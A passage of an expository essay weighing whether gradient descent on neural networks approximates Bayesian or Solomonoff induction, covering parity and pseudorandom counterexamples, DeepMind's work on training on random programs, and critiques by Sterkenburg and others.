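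This is strong evidence that gradient descent can find an algorithm that nobody programmed, but weaker evidence that it favours short programs by itself. Furman notes that weight decay drives the change here, and in MacKay's terms weight decay is a prior that the researchers chose.

Image classifiers are a more realistic example. Chris Olah and colleagues traced connections in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet, and found that its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network also uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object. Furman adds two kinds of indirect evidence. Theorists have found functions, mostly ones that take many successive steps to compute, for which a shallow network needs exponentially more weights than a deep one. Also, networks with different designs often learn similar internal features when they train on the same images.

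Furman acknowledges that such clean results are rare. He replies with a thought experiment in which neuroscientists study a games console by measuring its transistors and fail to find the program it is running. This is a fair reason not to reject the hypothesis yet, but it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Furman also concedes that nobody has defined what counts as a separate program when weights vary continuously, or explained how a local search finds good programs when known approximations to Solomonoff induction take exponential time.

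In a discussion below the post, a reader objected that only the learned function matters for generalisation, so a lookup table and the circle method predict equally well if they compute the same function on every input. Furman replied that the two still behave differently during training. Their losses are equal, but a small change to the weights affects them differently, so gradient descent can reach places from one that it couldn't easily reach from the other.

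### Whether SGD is the best affordable approximation

Jacob Cannell, who writes on the forum LessWrong, makes the stronger claim that SGD on neural networks comes close to the best computationally feasible approximation to full Bayesian inference. Networks can represent any logical circuit, so in his view another universal language for hypotheses would gain at most a constant factor. A large network can improve many overlapping circuits at once, while an exhaustive search tests one program at a time. Researchers have also tried many more elaborate optimisers, but few beat adjustments that require little extra computation, such as Adam, once computing time is counted.

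The record of other optimisers is good evidence that SGD is hard to beat at local search. But most of those optimisers also search locally, so they may all miss the same solutions. A constant factor can also be enormous. A network of fixed size has less memory than some programs need.

The 2021 posterior sampling results partly support Cannell, since the gain over a single SGD network took about 100,000 times as many passes through the data. But a deep ensemble, which also used SGD, achieved most of that gain with far less computation, so plain SGD was not the best computationally feasible method even there.

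### Short programs that gradient descent misses

Parity, the task that backpropagation learned slowly in the 1980s, is still the simplest counterexample. In one version, there are 100 inputs, and the label depends on whether an odd number of ten particular inputs are on. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the ten. Each random example rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong choices, so a Bayesian who considered them all would almost always find the right one after 50 examples.

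A standard method for solving linear equations needs slightly more than 100 examples and about a million simple operations. Gradient descent gets almost no guidance, because any nine of the relevant inputs give no information about the label. According to a reader of Furman's post, a network needs on the order of $n^k$ steps to find $k$ relevant inputs among $n$, or $10^{20}$ steps in this case.

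A pseudorandom function is a harder case. It is a short program with a secret key of perhaps 128 bits, and no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. A Bayesian who considered every key would usually identify the right one from slightly more than 128 bits of output. If SGD could do the same in a reasonable time, it would break the function's security. The same limit applies to all efficient learners. It therefore refutes a general claim that SGD approximates Solomonoff induction, but it does not show that any efficient method beats SGD.

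Furman accepts that SGD and Bayesian learning differ substantially, at least in theory. He adds that what SGD learns early can affect what it can learn later, which does not happen with exact Bayesian updating. He still thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account is about 80% of the full explanation.

The best reply is that the patterns in ordinary data are seldom so completely hidden. A picture of a car, for example, contains recognisable wheels. Training on intermediate answers can also help. The same reader recalled an experiment in which networks had to find the parity of several simple judgements about images. Networks given only the final answer stopped learning at around four judgements, but those given the separate judgements as targets could manage 20. A language model that has learned algebra from text could also find the right function for a parity puzzle by writing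 out the equations, which training on the puzzle alone wouldn't teach it to do.

### Training on the outputs of random programs

According to the log-loss argument for training on many tasks, a network trained on the outputs of random programs should learn to update on its input much as Solomonoff's predictor would. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with LSTMs, transformers and other networks in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024).

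They fed random programs to a simple universal computer and trained the networks to predict the output one symbol at a time. Since some programs never stop, they limited each program's length to $L$ bits, its running time to $s$ steps and its output to $n$ symbols. The target is then

$$M_{s,L,n}(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\ell(p)\le L,\ U^s(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

for outputs of up to $n$ symbols, where $U^s(p)$ is what program $p$ has printed after $s$ steps. As the limits rise, this approaches Solomonoff's $M(x)$. Any program that needs more than $s$ steps to print the data gets no weight, however short it is.

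Most random programs do nothing interesting. Choosing the instructions with unequal probabilities produced 137 times as many interesting programs. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, the predictor remains universal with unequal probabilities because it equals Solomonoff's predictor for some other universal computer. They also proved that training leads to the right predictor if data are unlimited and the network can both represent the predictor and find it. They called the last two assumptions unrealistic.

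Nobody can compute the exact Bayesian prediction for programs in general, so the researchers also tested the networks on a simpler kind of source, called a variable-order Markov source. In such a source, the chance of the next bit depends on the last few bits, and how many of them matter depends on what they are. If the last bit is a 1, for instance, it may be the only one that matters, but if it is a 0, the one or two bits before it may matter too. An efficient algorithm called context tree weighting computes the exact Bayesian prediction by averaging over all such sources up to a chosen depth.

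The largest LSTM and the largest transformer matched this exact predictor on 6,000 sequences of 256 bits, in which each bit could depend on up to 24 previous bits. Larger networks did better in every architecture. The LSTMs also handled sequences of 1,024 bits. Large transformers trained on random programs could transfer what they had learned to other tasks, which suggests that they had picked up patterns of some general use.

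The match with context tree weighting is good evidence that networks can learn to average over a huge number of hypotheses. But Markov sources are much simpler than programs, and the fact that larger networks did better doesn't show how far the largest ones were from the exact answer on program data.

### Small average errors and rare programs

Even a small average error can remove much of Solomonoff's guarantee on individual tasks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose total expected log loss exceeds the Bayesian mixture's by at most $\eta$ bits. When tasks appear as often as they did in training, the predictor's average extra squared error is at most a constant times $\eta$. On a single task with prior weight $w$, the extra error can be as large as about $\eta/w$. For a task whose shortest program has $K$ bits, that is about $\eta\,2^K$, so the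 possible error doubles with each additional bit of program length.

Suppose one training sequence in a million comes from a task with a distinctive opening and a completely predictable continuation. If a network treats the next 1,000 bits after that opening as coin tosses, it loses 1,000 bits on the task, while the exact mixture would lose at most 20. The network's failure adds only about 0.001 bits to its average loss, so training hardly penalises it.

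Li and Teng proved that such failures are possible, but did not show that trained networks fail this way. A network that had learned a general rule might handle rare cases well. Still, good average loss is poor evidence that a network meets the part of Solomonoff's guarantee that covers every computable source. Li and Teng also found that if no task becomes more than $c$ times as common as in training, the extra error is at most about $\log c + c\eta$. They take this as a reason to add training data for rare but important tasks.

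### Whether Solomonoff's predictor is an ideal at all

Sterkenburg doubts that it is meaningful to describe deep learning as approximating Solomonoff induction. For any computable prediction method, one can design a universal computer and set limits on time and length so that the method counts as an approximation. By this standard, every learning algorithm in use approximates Solomonoff induction, including those that predict poorly. This is the emptiness objection applied to the choice of computer instead of the choice of prior.

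He also argues that the theory gives little support to Occam's razor. Solomonoff's predictor converges on the truth because it gives every computable source some positive weight, and any other set of positive weights would also work. Computable approximations lack even this property, since no computable method converges on every computable sequence. The remaining advice is to include as many hypotheses as possible, which does not require Solomonoff's theory.

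Defenders have a reasonable reply to objections about the choice of computer. Bushnaq points out that the penalty for changing to another computer is at most the length of a program that translates between the two, which is typically short for the computers people usually consider. He shows that something similar holds with limited time and memory, if the second computer gets slightly more of both. A penalty of 1,000 bits hardly matters over a trillion tokens, but it could matter a great deal with records from only 200 patients, where a sensible prior is most valuable.

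With finite data, the choice of which programs get high weights also matters more than Sterkenburg's point about convergence suggests. If the best predictor has a weight of $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, the learner can lose a billion bits before it predicts as well, more than it could make up for on most datasets. The general theory does not settle which programs should get high weights, and Sterkenburg advises studying the particular biases of each learning method and the data that suit them. He accepts that the simplicity bias Mingard and colleagues measured may be significant, and objects only to treating it as a proxy for a universal one.

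The claim avoids his main objection if researchers fix the computer and the limits before running the test. Ozelim and Zenil did this and found that language models' probabilities were far from the exact posterior.
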